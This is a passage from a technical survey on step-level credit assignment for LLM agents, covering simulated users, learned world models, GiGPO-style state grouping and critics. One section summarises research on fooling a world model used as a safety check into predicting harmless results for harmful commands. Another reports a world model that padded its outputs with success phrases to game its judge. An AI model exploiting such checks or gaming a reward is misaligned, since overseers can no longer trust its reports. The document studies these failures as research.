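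A model's general ability is a poor predictor of how realistically it simulates a user. *OdysSim* (2026) found that Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4 were among the least realistic simulated customers, probably because their training had made them helpful and agreeable.

*MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter simulated user on human conversations, people's reports of what they had been thinking, and 13 difficult habits, such as judging the agent by a standard they never mention. Its calibration error on τ-bench was 0.069, compared with 0.188 for GPT-5.5. Agents trained with it scored higher than agents trained with GPT-5.5 when tested with each of nine other simulators, with an average score of 29.5 compared with 26.1. The trained agents were not tested with people.

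The calibration figures also call for some caution. Phan and colleagues name GPT-5.5 as the agent, but they report the same human success rate, 63.6%, that Zhou and colleagues measured with GPT-5.2. If Phan and colleagues reused the earlier human conversations, part of the calibration error reflects the difference between the two agents.

The records still have to meet the overlap condition. If past billing agents almost never refunded without checking, the log contains few double payments to learn from. A chat log may also leave out the most important outcome, the double payment itself, because a customer who was paid twice has no reason to write back.

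### Checking a small real sample

Zhou and colleagues recommend testing agents broadly in simulation and then having people complete a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and a range of difficulty. The same idea applies to a single decision. If the trainer randomly assigns 20 real customers to each billing action, the expected gap is +0.40 with a standard error of 0.13. The simulator's gap is −0.05, so even this small sample would probably be enough to detect the simulator's error.

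Smaller errors take many more customers to detect. To detect an error of 0.05 in the gap at two standard errors, the trainer would need about 540 customers for each action, and a 50-step task contains many decisions that might need checking. The trainer also has to repeat the check as the agent changes, because a simulator that was accurate for the old agent may be wrong in the situations that the new one reaches. The trainer also pays out real money every time it checks a hasty refund, and in the sample of 20, about ten of those refunds would be mistakes.

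## Learned world models

A world model is usually a language model trained on recordings to predict what the environment will return after an action. Trainers can use one where a hand-written simulator falls short, since a simulator contains only the rules somebody wrote and nobody can write down how every website, bank and customer behaves. The trainer can try different actions from the same simulated state without sending a real email or paying a real refund, but the resulting credit depends on the predictions being right.

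### From recordings to branches

A recording of an agent's work alternates between actions and observations. The agent clicks a button, for example, and the site returns a page. To train a world model, the trainer cuts the recording at some turn, shows the model everything up to and including the agent's action, and adjusts the model to make the recorded observation more probable. With hₜ for the history, aₜ for the action and oₜ₊₁ for the observation that followed, training minimizes

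$$L=-\sum_t \log \hat p\,(o_{t+1}\mid h_t,a_t)$$

Some models predict the whole next observation, and others predict only what changed. Li and colleagues find that predicting the whole observation suits short outputs, such as the result of a program, while predicting only the changes suits web pages, where a click may alter a few elements among thousands of tokens.

The state of this simulated world is text, so the trainer can copy it at any point. In the refund example, the trainer takes the conversation up to the agent's choice and adds a request for the invoice. The world model writes the customer's reply, the agent responds, and the two continue until the case ends. The trainer computes credit from many continuations, as with snapshots, but each final score comes from a simulated ending, so the credit is model-relative in Zhang's grading of evidence.

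A text world model also has no actual record of the account behind the conversation, so its continuations may differ on whether a colleague has already refunded the charge. This suits an agent that can't see the record, because its credit should average over both possibilities. But the average is right only if the model produces each possibility about as often as it really occurs.

The idea goes back to Dyna, which Richard Sutton designed in 1991. A Dyna program learned a model from its real steps, then practised on extra steps inside the model. Dreamer, from 2019, trained its policy on imagined sequences of compact numerical states. Language models made it possible to predict observations as readable text. *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (Yang, 2026) proposes a Dyna-like loop for costly tasks, in which agents practise mainly in the model and use the real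 world sparingly, to collect data and check results.

### Models of websites, tools and code

*WebWorld* (Xiao, Tu and colleagues, 2026) trained models of the open web on 1.06 million trajectories. Programs that clicked around sites at random produced 293,000 of them, agents exploring with their own goals produced 38,000, and agents carrying out assigned tasks produced 94,000. The rest includes versions converted to other page formats and material from other sources.

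GPT-4o compared each predicted page with the real one. The largest WebWorld model scored 71.0% for predicting the effect of an action correctly, and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 71.3%. In a second test, a judge saw a real page and a simulated one and chose the more realistic. A perfect imitation would be chosen 50% of the time. The result for the smallest WebWorld model depended on the judge. GPT-4o chose its page 42.2% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.1 chose it 31.7% of the time.

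WebWorld only supplies practice runs for training. An agent carried out tasks inside the world model, and the researchers fine-tuned smaller agents on 8,000 of the successful runs. The smaller agents learned to copy the steps in those runs, so a hasty refund would have counted as a good example if the run happened to end well.

Xiao and colleagues also used WebWorld to compare individual actions, though not for training. Before each move, the agent proposed several actions, WebWorld predicted the page each would lead to, and another model picked the best action. With three candidates, this raised the score on MiniWoB++, a set of small web tasks, from 64.3% to 65.5% when GPT-4o chose and to 67.5% when GPT-5 chose, so 2 of the 3.2 points gained with GPT-5 came from using a better judge.

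*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a report by Alibaba's Qwen team, extends the approach to seven kinds of environment, including terminals, software repositories, phones and tools that use the Model Context Protocol. The team had more than 10 million recorded trajectories to draw on. It first trained the model on recordings, then taught it to write out its reasoning before each prediction, and finally used reinforcement learning to reward predictions that closely matched the real observations. The largest version scored 58.7 out of 100 on the team's own benchmark, just ahead of GPT-5.4 at 58.3. Its lowest score was 37.8, for predicting search results.

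Like WebWorld, Qwen-AgentWorld supplies practice runs. In one experiment it simulated 4,000 environments for office-style work such as scheduling and sorting email, and a scoring guide for each task described how the run should end. In other experiments, added instructions controlled the simulation. For tool use, they specified the hidden state of the databases and when the model should return errors or incomplete results. For search, they set up entirely fictional worlds, so that the agent couldn't answer from memory or mistake an invented fact for a real one.

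*LLMs as Scalable, General-Purpose Simulators* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) shows that a world model doesn't always need special training. Its method, UI-Simulator, prompted GPT-4o-mini to simulate web and phone screens by outlining the next screen, describing its contents and then converting the description into a structured page. A teacher agent explored these screens, and the system afterward wrote a task to match each run. A smaller agent then learned to imitate the runs, so UI-Simulator also provides practice without assigning credit to individual steps.

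According to Xiao and colleagues, DreamGym's 8-billion-parameter world model was trained on about 14,000 trajectories from the web benchmarks WebArena and WebShop, and it looks up past experience when it makes predictions.

| World model | What the agent practised | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebWorld | Web tasks, 8-billion-parameter agent | WebArena | 9.8% | 20.7% |
| WebWorld | Web tasks, 14-billion-parameter agent | WebArena | 15.1% | 24.3% |
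| UI-Simulator | Web screens | WebArena | 2.3% | 6.3% |
| Qwen-AgentWorld | Office-style work | Claw-Eval | 65.4 | 69.7 |
| Qwen-AgentWorld | Tools, without added instructions | Tool Decathlon | 32.4% | 31.5% |
| Qwen-AgentWorld | Tools, with added instructions | Tool Decathlon | 32.4% | 36.1% |
| Qwen-AgentWorld | Fictional searches | WideSearch, item score | 34.0 | 50.3 |

The agents were tested outside the world models, so the gains are not just better scores in simulation. The WebArena results for WebWorld and UI-Simulator can't be compared with each other because they come from different agents and test set-ups.

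Practice in a world model can beat practice in the real environment. When Wang and colleagues collected their data in WebArena itself, the trained agent solved 4.3% of the tasks, compared with 6.3% after simulated practice, a difference of about 16 tasks out of 812. They attribute the gap partly to real searches that found nothing and pages that required a login. In the Qwen team's search experiment, simulated practice reached 50.3 and practice with a live search engine 45.6 over the first 60 training steps. The simulated search results omitted full answers by design, and the agent trained on them learned to open more pages, while the agent trained with the live engine learned to open fewer. Opening more pages helped on this test, but it also shows how directly an agent picks up the peculiarities of its world model.

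Li and colleagues explain that Meta's Code World Model, which has 32 billion parameters, predicts what a program prints, what it returns and how it ends. Its training data include step-by-step records of running Python programs. The model does not compute credit, but its predictions could replace running the code in a branch.

### Predicting the score

A trainer who only wants to compare runs may not need to simulate every screen. In *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models*, Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026) train agents that write machine-learning programs, each of which occupies its own processor while it runs. Their method, World Model RL (WMRL), has a language model read the finished program and predict its score. GRPO then uses the predicted scores as rewards, so every step in a run receives the same credit.

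WMRL actually executes about 10% of the groups. After each training step, it uses these groups to refit a map from predicted scores to real ones. The map must be monotone, so a higher predicted score never gets a lower corrected one. The executed groups also get more weight in the update, and this weight rises when the corrected predictions become less accurate.

For a 9-billion-parameter agent, the average leaderboard percentile on new machine-learning tasks was:

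| Source of rewards | GPU-hours | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| No training | n/a | 9.6 |
| Real execution | 1,174 | 18.8 |
| Predicted scores alone | 330 | 16.1 |
| WMRL | 349 | 21.6 |

Training on uncorrected predictions scored 2.7 points lower than training on real execution, while WMRL scored higher than real execution with less than a third of the compute. The accompanying theory predicts that WMRL will eventually match training on real rewards but gives no reason for it to do better, so chance may account for some of its lead.

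A monotone map can correct exaggerated scores but not scores in the wrong order. Suppose the world model has the same fault as the mock ledger that couldn't record a second refund. It predicts a success rate of 0.95 after a hasty refund and 0.90 after a request for the invoice, when the real rates are 0.50 and 0.90. The map can't reverse the order of the predictions, so the best fit sends both to the weighted average of the real rates, 0.82. In the predicted groups, the credit for a hasty refund changes from the wrong +0.04 to zero, while the executed groups still give the true −0.32. Right after the method's warm-up phase, each executed group counts twice as much as a predicted one, which makes the average credit about −0.06. This has the correct sign but is less than a fifth of the true size.

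Training a predictor on real results can improve how it ranks options. In *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026), training on the results of executed programs raised a model's accuracy at picking the better of two programs from 54.5% to 79.4%. Its accuracy was 71.5% on pairs where it had seen neither program before.

Score prediction can also give credit to a single decision. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes LM2LM, a system that trains a model to propose changes to how other language models are trained. The model generates eight proposals from the same point in a research project, and GPT-6 Sol uses records of real experiments to predict how much each would help. Each proposal's credit is its predicted benefit relative to the group average, adjusted for repeated or unusual ideas. Of the systems described here, LM2LM comes closest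 to step-level credit, but it credits only an experiment's immediate benefit, not what the agent would learn from the result for later experiments.

### Errors that accumulate

If a world model predicts each step correctly 98% of the time and its errors are independent, about 36% of 50-step runs will contain no error (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36). Li and colleagues cite a one-step accuracy of about 99% in simple, structured text worlds, which would raise the share of error-free runs to about 61%.

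These figures assume that errors are independent, which is unlikely to be exactly true. A world model's earlier output becomes part of its input, so one error makes others more likely. For example, if the model generates a false order number at turn 5, it may keep using it for the rest of the run. But if errors cluster in a few difficult tasks, more of the other runs will be free of them.

The published fidelity scores don't measure how fast errors build up. WebWorld's test of long runs and the Qwen team's benchmark both give the model the true history before each prediction. During practice, the history consists of the model's own predictions, so a model could do well on either test and still drift after twenty turns.

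As with a hand-built simulator, errors that affect both actions alike weaken the credit without changing its sign. Suppose that once an error occurs, a billing case ends correctly half the time, whatever the agent did at the start. If 50 steps follow the choice and the model is 98% accurate at each step, the gap between asking for the invoice and refunding at once shrinks from 0.40 to about 0.15. The trainer then needs more than ten times as many branches to measure the gap equally well.

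### Policies that seek out the model's mistakes

Training exploits errors in a world model, as it does in a simulator, even when those errors are random at first. If eight proposals are equally good and the typical prediction error is 0.1, the highest-rated one will look about 0.14 better than it is.

Lin and colleagues measured the effect by executing proposals at several stages of training and comparing the predicted advantages with the real ones. They scored agreement from 1 (same direction) through 0 (unrelated) to −1 (opposite directions). When the world model kept its original 100 records, agreement fell from 0.69 at training step 16 to −0.42 at step 128. By then, training on the predicted credit was pushing the agent away from the better proposals.

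For one change to an optimizer (the procedure that updates a model's parameters), the world model predicted a benefit of between 0.7 and 1.25 on a normalized scale, but the real result was −1.46. By step 64, 79% of the proposals for one model family contained the change, up from 30%, and nothing in the predicted rewards revealed the mistake.

A world model can also learn to exploit the judge that scores its predictions. During reinforcement learning, the Qwen team's model began adding phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", which raised its score without making its predictions more accurate. The team countered this partly by using programs to check some of the answers. Xiao and colleagues report that WebWorld still predicts overly favourable outcomes that suit the agent's action. For a billing agent, a model with this bias might simulate a bank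 that accepts every refund.

### Few records of irreversible actions

An agent most needs a learned world model when an action can't be undone, but these actions are the hardest to learn about from recordings because careful people seldom take them and trainers who collect data safely avoid them. Yang points out that costly actions tend to be rare and may have large advantages, so missing a few examples can matter a great deal.

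Suppose a company's records contain 10,000 complaints, and careful staff refunded immediately in only 20 of them. The estimated success rate of immediate refunds then has a standard error of 0.11, compared with 0.003 for asking for the invoice. The problem would again barely affect average accuracy, since getting all 20 refunds wrong would lower it by only 0.2 percentage points at that step.

Cleaning the data can remove the evidence that actions can fail. For their 94,000 task runs, Xiao and colleagues kept only successes. If a trainer did the same with a hundred billing cases, only 72 requests and 10 hasty refunds would remain, all of which ended well. A model trained on them would predict success after either action, so both would get zero credit. The Qwen team similarly removed phone, browser and desktop recordings disrupted by CAPTCHAs or server errors. This made it easier to learn what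 an action normally does but left fewer examples of actions that fail.

Even a complete record may not include the harm. The Qwen team gives an email command that returns "sent" as one example of a tool call worth learning from. A model can learn to predict that reply perfectly without learning anything about the person who receives the email. Similarly, a bank's confirmation looks the same whether or not the customer was owed the money. Hidden reasons behind the recorded choices also bias the model's predictions. If staff refunded only flagged accounts, the model will predict that refunds work for everyone.

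The trainer can fill some gaps by giving the model instructions. Qwen-AgentWorld can simulate service failures and incomplete results on request, and the runs that used such instructions did better on Tool Decathlon. A trainer could likewise tell the model that a colleague had already paid the refund. Like varying a simulator, this helps only with failures the trainer already knows about.

### Short branches, penalties and real checks

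A short branch limits how far errors can build up. The trainer starts from a real recorded state, simulates h steps, and then uses a critic to estimate the value of the state reached:

$$\hat Q_h(s_t,a_t)=\mathbb{E}\big[\hat V(\hat s_{t+h})\big]$$

If a world model is 98% accurate per step, about 90% of five-step branches contain no error. The remaining risk lies with the critic, which has to predict consequences that appear after the branch ends. For example, five simulated turns won't reveal a double payment that shows up only when the customer's bank statement arrives.

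WebWorld's comparison of possible next pages is a one-step version of this method. Each prediction started from a real page, and the gains of 1.2 and 3.2 points suggest that short predictions are useful. The model's quality still matters. When GPT-4o both predicted and judged the pages, the score fell from 64.3% to 63.8%.

A trainer can also lower the reward where the world model is unsure. One way is to generate several predictions, measure their disagreement u and use

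$$\tilde R=\hat R-\lambda u$$

where R̂ is the predicted reward and λ sets the strength of the penalty. This discourages the agent from moving into situations that the model knows little about. It doesn't catch mistakes on which all the predictions agree, such as a refund that they all expect the bank to accept. And when an action loses credit because the records hardly contain it, that is a reason for caution rather than evidence that the action is bad.

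WMRL's weighting is a related remedy, although it shifts weight to real results instead of penalizing uncertain predictions. The weighting, which reduces noise, raised scores by 0.9 to 1.7 points on its own compared with mixing real and predicted rewards. The refitted map, which corrects bias, raised them more, by 2.2 to 2.8 points, and the two together raised them by 2.9 to 4.8 points.

Regular checks against reality have the strongest evidence. Lin and colleagues paused training three times, executed the proposals that the world model rated highest, and added the results to its records. In a longer run with a fourth check, agreement between the estimated and real advantages stayed between 0.50 and 0.71, but it turned negative without the checks. The harmful optimizer change fell to 8% of proposals after the first check showed it was a mistake.

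The choice of which proposals to check also mattered. With 200 real experiments in each case, the trained agent's average gain was 17.1 when the extra checks went to the highest-rated proposals and 10.8 when they went to randomly chosen ones. Adding 100 random records before training and making no further checks gave 14.8. Training reinforces the highest-rated proposals, so overestimating them does the most harm.

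This remedy is much harder to use for irreversible actions. A failed experiment in LM2LM wastes some computing time. A billing system that followed the same rule would make real payments in the cases where the world model predicted the best results from paying, including its worst overestimates. The trainer can cap the amounts or have a person approve each payment, but then the checks cover only payments that somebody was willing to risk.

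### Attacks on world models

An agent can also use a world model as a safety check, to predict what a command would do before running it. *False Prophets* (Imgrund, Wimbauer and colleagues, 2026) examines how an attacker could exploit this. If the model predicts a harmless result for a harmful command, the agent may run it. A world model that keeps the full history in its context may also reveal a password or key that the agent has since deleted from the real system.

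The researchers described seven kinds of difficult script and had a free language model generate 100 scripts of each kind. They ran each script in a sandbox and compared the real output with the output predicted by the 35-billion-parameter Qwen-AgentWorld and by Code World Model. They consider four of the error types fundamental and think better models could fix the other three.

| What the prediction depends on | Assessment | Wrong output, Qwen-AgentWorld | Wrong output, Code World Model |
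|---|---|---|---|
| Networks, clocks and devices outside the script | Fundamental | 95% | 89% |
| Chance or the timing of parallel processes | Fundamental | 69% | 91% |
| Details of the installed software | Fundamental | 59% | 91% |
| How long a computation takes | Fundamental | 52% | 69% |
| Very long output | Fixable | 75% | 84% |
| Code that resembles a familiar routine but differs from it | Fixable | 9% | 69% |
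| Instructions hidden in the script | Fixable | 4% | 45% |

Running time is on the fundamental list because, as Alan Turing proved in 1936, no program can predict for every other program whether it will finish. The outside world and chance are on the list because the script doesn't contain the answer.

The paper's headline attack success rate of 95% is the highest in its table. It means that Qwen-AgentWorld failed to predict the exact output of 95 out of 100 scripts, not that an attacker took over 95% of systems. Some of those outputs, such as the current time, are almost impossible to match. In 87% of the same cases, the model still correctly predicted whether the script would report success. Imgrund and colleagues deliberately published no complete attack, and knew of no publicly available agent that relied on a world model.

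For credit assignment, the direction of a world model's errors matters more than its overall accuracy. Qwen-AgentWorld correctly predicted the exit code (the number that reports success or failure) for 97% of scripts that finished normally, 49% of those that ran out of time or memory, and 31% of those that ended in an error, though there were only 13 of these. Code World Model had a stronger bias in the same direction, with 88%, 1% and 8% respectively. A trainer who computed credit from such predictions would overrate risky actions even without an attacker.

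Imgrund and colleagues recommend giving the world model current information about the real system and sampling several predictions to reveal results that depend on chance. If a script needs a random number or the date, the agent can fix the value in advance and use it in both the prediction and the real run. They also advise treating the agent and the world model as untrusted and placing limits on the real system. For a billing agent, the bank account would then need its own cap on refunds that applies whatever the world model predicts.

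## Comparing separate runs that reach the same state

A trainer who can restart a task but can't return to the middle of a run can still compare decisions when separate runs happen to reach the same state. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) introduces GiGPO, a method based on this idea. As in GRPO, the agent attempts the same task several times (eight in the paper's tests) from the same first state. A program then finds turns where the environment was in an identical state, such as the same page of search results, and compares what followed each action taken there. The agent generates no extra text for this, and the added calculation takes about half a second of a six-minute training iteration.

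Each turn gets two credits. The whole-run credit is GRPO's. The step credit compares the later reward from that turn with the average over all visits to the same state. Write R_i for the final reward of run i, T_i for its last turn and γ for a discount factor of at most 1, which makes a later success count for less:

$$A^{\text{run}}_i=\frac{R_i-\bar R}{F},\qquad D_{i,t}=\gamma^{\,T_i-t}R_i,\qquad A^{\text{step}}_{i,t}=\frac{D_{i,t}-\bar D(s_{i,t})}{F'}$$

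$$A_{i,t}=A^{\text{run}}_i+\omega A^{\text{step}}_{i,t}$$

Here R̄ is the average reward of the group, and D̄(s) is the average of D over all visits to state s. The divisors F and F′ are either standard deviations or 1. Feng and colleagues set ω to 1. If no state repeats, every step credit is zero and only GRPO's credit remains.

In one of the GiGPO paper's shopping examples, a run opens the wrong item from a results page, goes back, opens the right item and succeeds. A second run reaches the same results page, clicks through to the next page and fails. GRPO gives both item clicks in the first run the same credit. GiGPO ranks the right item first, the wrong item second because success took longer to reach after that click, and the next-page click last.

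Step credit helps most in the middle of a run. When the billing agent opened the wrong account at turn 3, whole-run credit added −0.52 to the credit for each later action. If several runs open the same wrong account, GiGPO compares their later actions with one another, so the step credit leaves out the −0.52, but the whole-run credit still includes it. With ω and both divisors equal to 1, and ignoring discounting, an action after the mistake receives on average about twice its advantage, minus 0.52. Relative to the advantage, the error is therefore half as large as it would be with whole-run credit alone.

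Feng and colleagues tested GiGPO with two sizes of the Qwen2.5 model on WebShop and on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-only world. The table gives success rates for the version of GiGPO that does not divide by the standard deviation.

| Model | Test | PPO | GRPO | GiGPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | ALFWorld | 54.4% | 72.8% | 86.1% |
| 1.5 billion parameters | WebShop | 51.5% | 56.8% | 67.4% |
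| 7 billion parameters | ALFWorld | 80.4% | 77.6% | 90.2% |
| 7 billion parameters | WebShop | 68.7% | 66.1% | 75.2% |

Later comparisons make the size of the gain less certain. *Beyond Trajectory-Level Attribution* (Cheng, He and colleagues, 2026) trained the smaller model with both methods, and GiGPO still led GRPO by 13 points on ALFWorld, but by only 2.5 on WebShop. *AdaStep* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite pattern with Qwen3-1.7B. Both methods scored 71.1% on ALFWorld, but on WebShop GiGPO scored 64.6% and GRPO 38.8%.

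### Eight runs of one refund request

All eight runs of a refund request begin in the same state, so the step group for the opening choice contains the same eight runs as the whole-run group. Apart from discounting, the two credits are equal, and GiGPO adds no information about this choice beyond what GRPO provides. If a run reaches a refund by luck, its opening choice gets positive credit from both groups.

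There is also a 17% chance (0.8⁸) that none of the eight runs pays a refund immediately, which leaves nothing to compare. In another 34% of groups, exactly one run does, and the estimated gap between asking and refunding then has a standard error of 0.51, larger than the true gap of 0.40. Comparisons become rarer as the agent improves. Once it refunds immediately only 5% of the time, 66% of groups contain no immediate refund. Feng and colleagues saw the groups on ALFWorld settle at six to eight members late in training because the eight runs had become so alike, but even a large group provides little information if every member took the same action.

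Discounting can favour the wrong action. With γ = 0.95, if asking for the invoice makes the case twelve turns longer, it gets a lower step credit than refunding at once, because 0.9 × 0.95¹² is about 0.49. The whole-run credit is not discounted here, so it still favours asking.

*When Denser Credit Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes reducing the luck in these comparisons by averaging the results of runs that took the same action. Suppose two of the eight runs refund at once and one of them succeeds, while five of the six runs that make a request succeed. The group average is 0.75, so GiGPO (with F′ = 1 and no discount) gives the successful refund +0.25 and the failed one −0.75. Averaging by action gives both −0.25. The method then shrinks estimates that rest on only a few visits.

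### Matching the history as well as the screen

Two runs can reach the same screen after different earlier steps. Suppose an agent has read the invoice in half of its visits to a payment screen, and payments succeed 90% of the time when it has and 50% when it hasn't. The overall success rate is 70%, so the same click on "pay" receives an average credit of +0.20 with the invoice and −0.20 without it. GiGPO attributes this difference to the click, although it comes from the earlier decision to read the invoice.

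*Hierarchy-of-Groups Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (He, Feng and colleagues, 2026) introduces HGPO, which groups turns by how much recent history they share. One group contains turns with the same current state, a smaller one contains turns that also share the previous state, and so on back to K earlier states. The step credit is a weighted average over these groups, with more weight on closer matches. With K = 2, the weights are 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, from the loosest match to the closest.

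Requiring turns to share recent history as well as their current state leaves few turns to compare. On ALFWorld, about 97% of turns shared their current state with another turn, but only 19% also shared the four states before it. On WebShop, the share fell from 90% to 9%. He et al. also tried training only on fully matched turns, but this failed.

When the agent remembered two earlier turns, the smaller model scored 71.5% on WebShop with HGPO, compared with 66.5% with GiGPO. But extending the memory to four turns raised GiGPO's score to 73.2%, so part of the problem may be how little the agent could remember. *SHADOW* (Liu, Lu and Yang, 2026) takes a related approach and avoids comparing states whose later dynamics are inconsistent.

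### Joining runs into a graph

GiGPO scores each visit to a state by how that run ended. *Cross-Rollout Bellman Closure for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that GiGPO ignores what other runs achieved from the next state. A sensible step in a run that later fails can therefore score poorly, even if another run succeeded from the state it led to. Early in training on ALFWorld, Cheng and colleagues found that about 22% of the steps in failed runs made progress, while 65% of the steps in successful runs did not.

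Their method, GraphGPO, merges identical states from all runs into one graph and measures how far each state is from success. For an action a that leads from s to s′, the step reward is

$$R^{\text{graph}}(s,a,s')=\kappa^{\,d(s')+c(s,a)},\qquad 0<\kappa<1$$

where c is the cost of the action (always 1 in the experiments) and d(s′) is the lowest total cost of any recorded path from s′ to success. A state with no such path gets the largest distance in the graph plus one. GraphGPO compares these rewards among all actions recorded from s, and adds the whole-run credit.

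The supporting proofs assume a deterministic environment, in which the same action always has the same result. Refund requests don't meet that assumption. Suppose the agent sees "payment accepted" after every hasty refund, whether or not the case ends well. A single lucky ending then creates a path from that message to success that is shorter than the path through the invoice. The graph credit now ranks refunding above asking, because it uses the best recorded path regardless of how often that path fails. This can happen in 57% of groups of eight, the chance that at least one hasty refund succeeds. The trainer could counter it by assigning refunds a high cost, since the method allows costs in money. The method's largest gain over GiGPO was on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle with fixed rules, where it scored 87.0% to GiGPO's 76.9%.

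Yuan, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Graph-Enhanced Policy Optimization in LLM Agent Training*, use a graph differently. Their method, GEPO, merges states with similar text and looks for bottlenecks, which are states that lie on many of the shortest paths between other states. If an action leads to a bottleneck relevant to the task, GEPO multiplies the action's whole-run credit by a larger factor. The factor is always positive, so a lucky refund keeps its positive credit and may gain more.

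### Weighting the step credit

AdaStep keeps GiGPO's groups but gives each state its own weight in place of ω. Wang and colleagues treat a step credit as the true advantage plus noise, and choose the weight w that brings the weighted credit closest to the true advantage in mean squared error. If the visits are independent samples, the answer is

$$w(s)=\frac{\mathrm{Var}_a[Q(s,a)]}{\mathrm{Var}(R\mid s)}=1-\frac{\mathbb E_a[\mathrm{Var}(R\mid s,a)]}{\mathrm{Var}(R\mid s)}$$

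The weight w is the share of the variation in reward that comes from the choice of action rather than from what happens afterward. In the refund example, the choice contributes 0.8 × 0.08² + 0.2 × 0.32² ≈ 0.026 of a total variance of 0.82 × 0.18 ≈ 0.148, so w is about 0.17. In a large group, the step credit for a lucky refund falls from +0.18 to +0.03. The combined credit falls from +0.36 to +0.21 but stays positive, because the weight applies only to the step credit and not to the whole-run credit.

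Wang and colleagues give a case in which the weight does correct a sign. Two shopping runs chose the right flavour on the same page and succeeded, one after 8 steps and the other after 23. GiGPO gave the identical clicks +3.33 in the shorter run and −1.51 in the longer one, mainly because of discounting. AdaStep gave them +1.07 and +0.35.

Estimating w requires a group to contain at least two different actions, each taken at least twice. Only about half of the refund groups would qualify. For groups that don't, a default weight of 1 worked best, with 82.4% success on WebShop versus 80.1% for a weight of 0. A group with a single refund therefore keeps its full step credit, even though it has the least evidence about refunds. Across three models and three benchmarks, AdaStep beat GiGPO by 0.5 to 9.4 points.

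*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets the balance for each response by how surprising it was, given the probabilities the model had assigned to its tokens. Step credit gets more weight when the response is more surprising. On ALFWorld with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, this method reached 96.9% success, compared with 93.1% for the best fixed mixture. Shuffling the surprise scores among the turns of a run lowered success to 88.5%, so it matters which turn gets which weight. Each result is from the best checkpoint of a single training run. The balance makes no difference to the opening refund decision, because both credits are the same there.

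The next table compares the main repairs with the GiGPO scores reported alongside them, all for Qwen2.5 models.

| Method | Parameters | ALFWorld, GiGPO | ALFWorld, new method | WebShop, GiGPO | WebShop, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HGPO, four turns of memory | 1.5 billion | 93.3% | 94.9% | 73.2% | 78.1% |
| HGPO, four turns of memory | 7 billion | 95.6% | 96.0% | 77.8% | 79.3% |
| GraphGPO | 1.5 billion | 90.9% | 92.7% | 73.8% | 78.7% |
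| GraphGPO | 7 billion | 94.3% | 95.3% | 78.4% | 80.3% |
| GEPO | 1.5 billion | 86.1% | 92.9% | 67.4% | 80.6% |
| GEPO | 7 billion | 90.2% | 96.3% | 75.2% | 82.5% |
| AdaStep | 7 billion | 92.7% | 97.7% | 77.6% | 82.4% |

GiGPO's score with the smaller model ranges from 86.1% to 93.3% on ALFWorld, depending on the set-up, so the new methods can't be ranked by comparing rows. GEPO also used sixteen runs per task where the others used eight. With eight runs, its larger model scored 78.5% on WebShop, slightly below HGPO.

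### When states rarely repeat

ALFWorld suits these methods unusually well because its short, standard descriptions recur constantly. In the training runs of *PGPO* (2026), another extension of GiGPO, 81% of actions fell into groups of eight or more and only 3% had no match. Web research is less repetitive. In *KnowGPO*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained search agents with GiGPO and with GRPO. GiGPO was 4.4 points ahead on one benchmark, level on a second and 2 points behind on part of a third.

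They instead match runs by what the agent has learned. For each question, a language model lists the facts needed to answer it, and a second model checks after every search which of those facts the agent has found. Searches that start from the same set of known facts form a group, and each earns credit for the new facts it adds. This beat GRPO by 5.9 points on BrowseComp-ZH and 5.2 on GAIA. But the list is drawn from the correct answer and an earlier successful run, so the method only works on tasks that have already been solved.

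Conversations are harder still to match, because two customers almost never word their messages identically. In *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have the agent write a short hidden note before each action, recording what the task needs, what is missing and what the last tools returned. Turns with equivalent notes form a group. Even so, only 30% of turns had a usable match early in training and 48% at the end.

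The test used τ²-bench's retail tasks, with a simulated customer whose replies each lost about 40% of their sentences before reaching the agent. A 2-billion-parameter model scored 40.6% with the new method and 24.0% with GRPO. Unlike GRPO, the new method started with a short round of supervised training, but another method with the same start scored only 28.1%.

The notes record which details the agent knows, but the matching ignores the values of those details. A billing agent in the wrong account could therefore match one in the right account, which would bring back the extra −0.52. The notes may also be wrong. In earlier tests, agents marked as missing about half of the details they had received.

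Looser matching always risks grouping states that should be kept separate. *BiPACE* (2026) groups states that produce similar internal activity in the model, and *Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses value estimates from similar states when exact matches are scarce. Yuan and colleagues warn that text similarity can merge states that differ in a small but important detail. For example, "refund pending" and "refund paid" look alike, but asking the bank for a payment has very different consequences in each case.

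*Learning from All-Failed Groups via First-Visit Coverage in Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) shows that when every run in a group fails and the final reward is the only signal, comparing runs at shared states gives every step zero credit, as GRPO does. If success takes twenty correct choices in a row and the agent makes each with probability 0.5, the trainer needs on average at least 131,000 groups of eight runs before one contains a success.

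### Tasks that cannot start again

Even when observations match exactly, *RELACE* (2026) notes, the underlying states may differ. For example, the billing screen may look the same whether or not a colleague has already sent the customer a refund. If all eight runs start from the same saved test account, they at least begin with the same refund status. On a live account, that status can change between runs.

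ALFWorld and WebShop are easy to restart, and a purchase in WebShop spends no money. If a trainer ran the eight attempts one after another on a real customer's account, there would be only a 21% chance (0.8⁷) that none of the first seven had paid a hasty refund before the eighth began. Using eight customers with similar complaints avoids the need to restart, but the customer and the amount the company owes then differ between runs.

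## Learned critics, judges and redistributed rewards

A trainer who can handle each customer only once can still assign credit to individual steps by predicting the outcome. A critic, the second model that PPO trains, estimates the chance of success before and after an action, and the change in its estimate is the action's credit. This requires only one run, and no other run has to reach a matching state. However, the critic's estimates for hasty refunds are based only on earlier hasty refunds in its training data.

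### Credit from two predictions

Let V now stand for the critic's estimate and r_t for the reward at step t, which is 0 until the run ends. The temporal-difference error, or TD error, compares the estimate before a step with the estimate after it:

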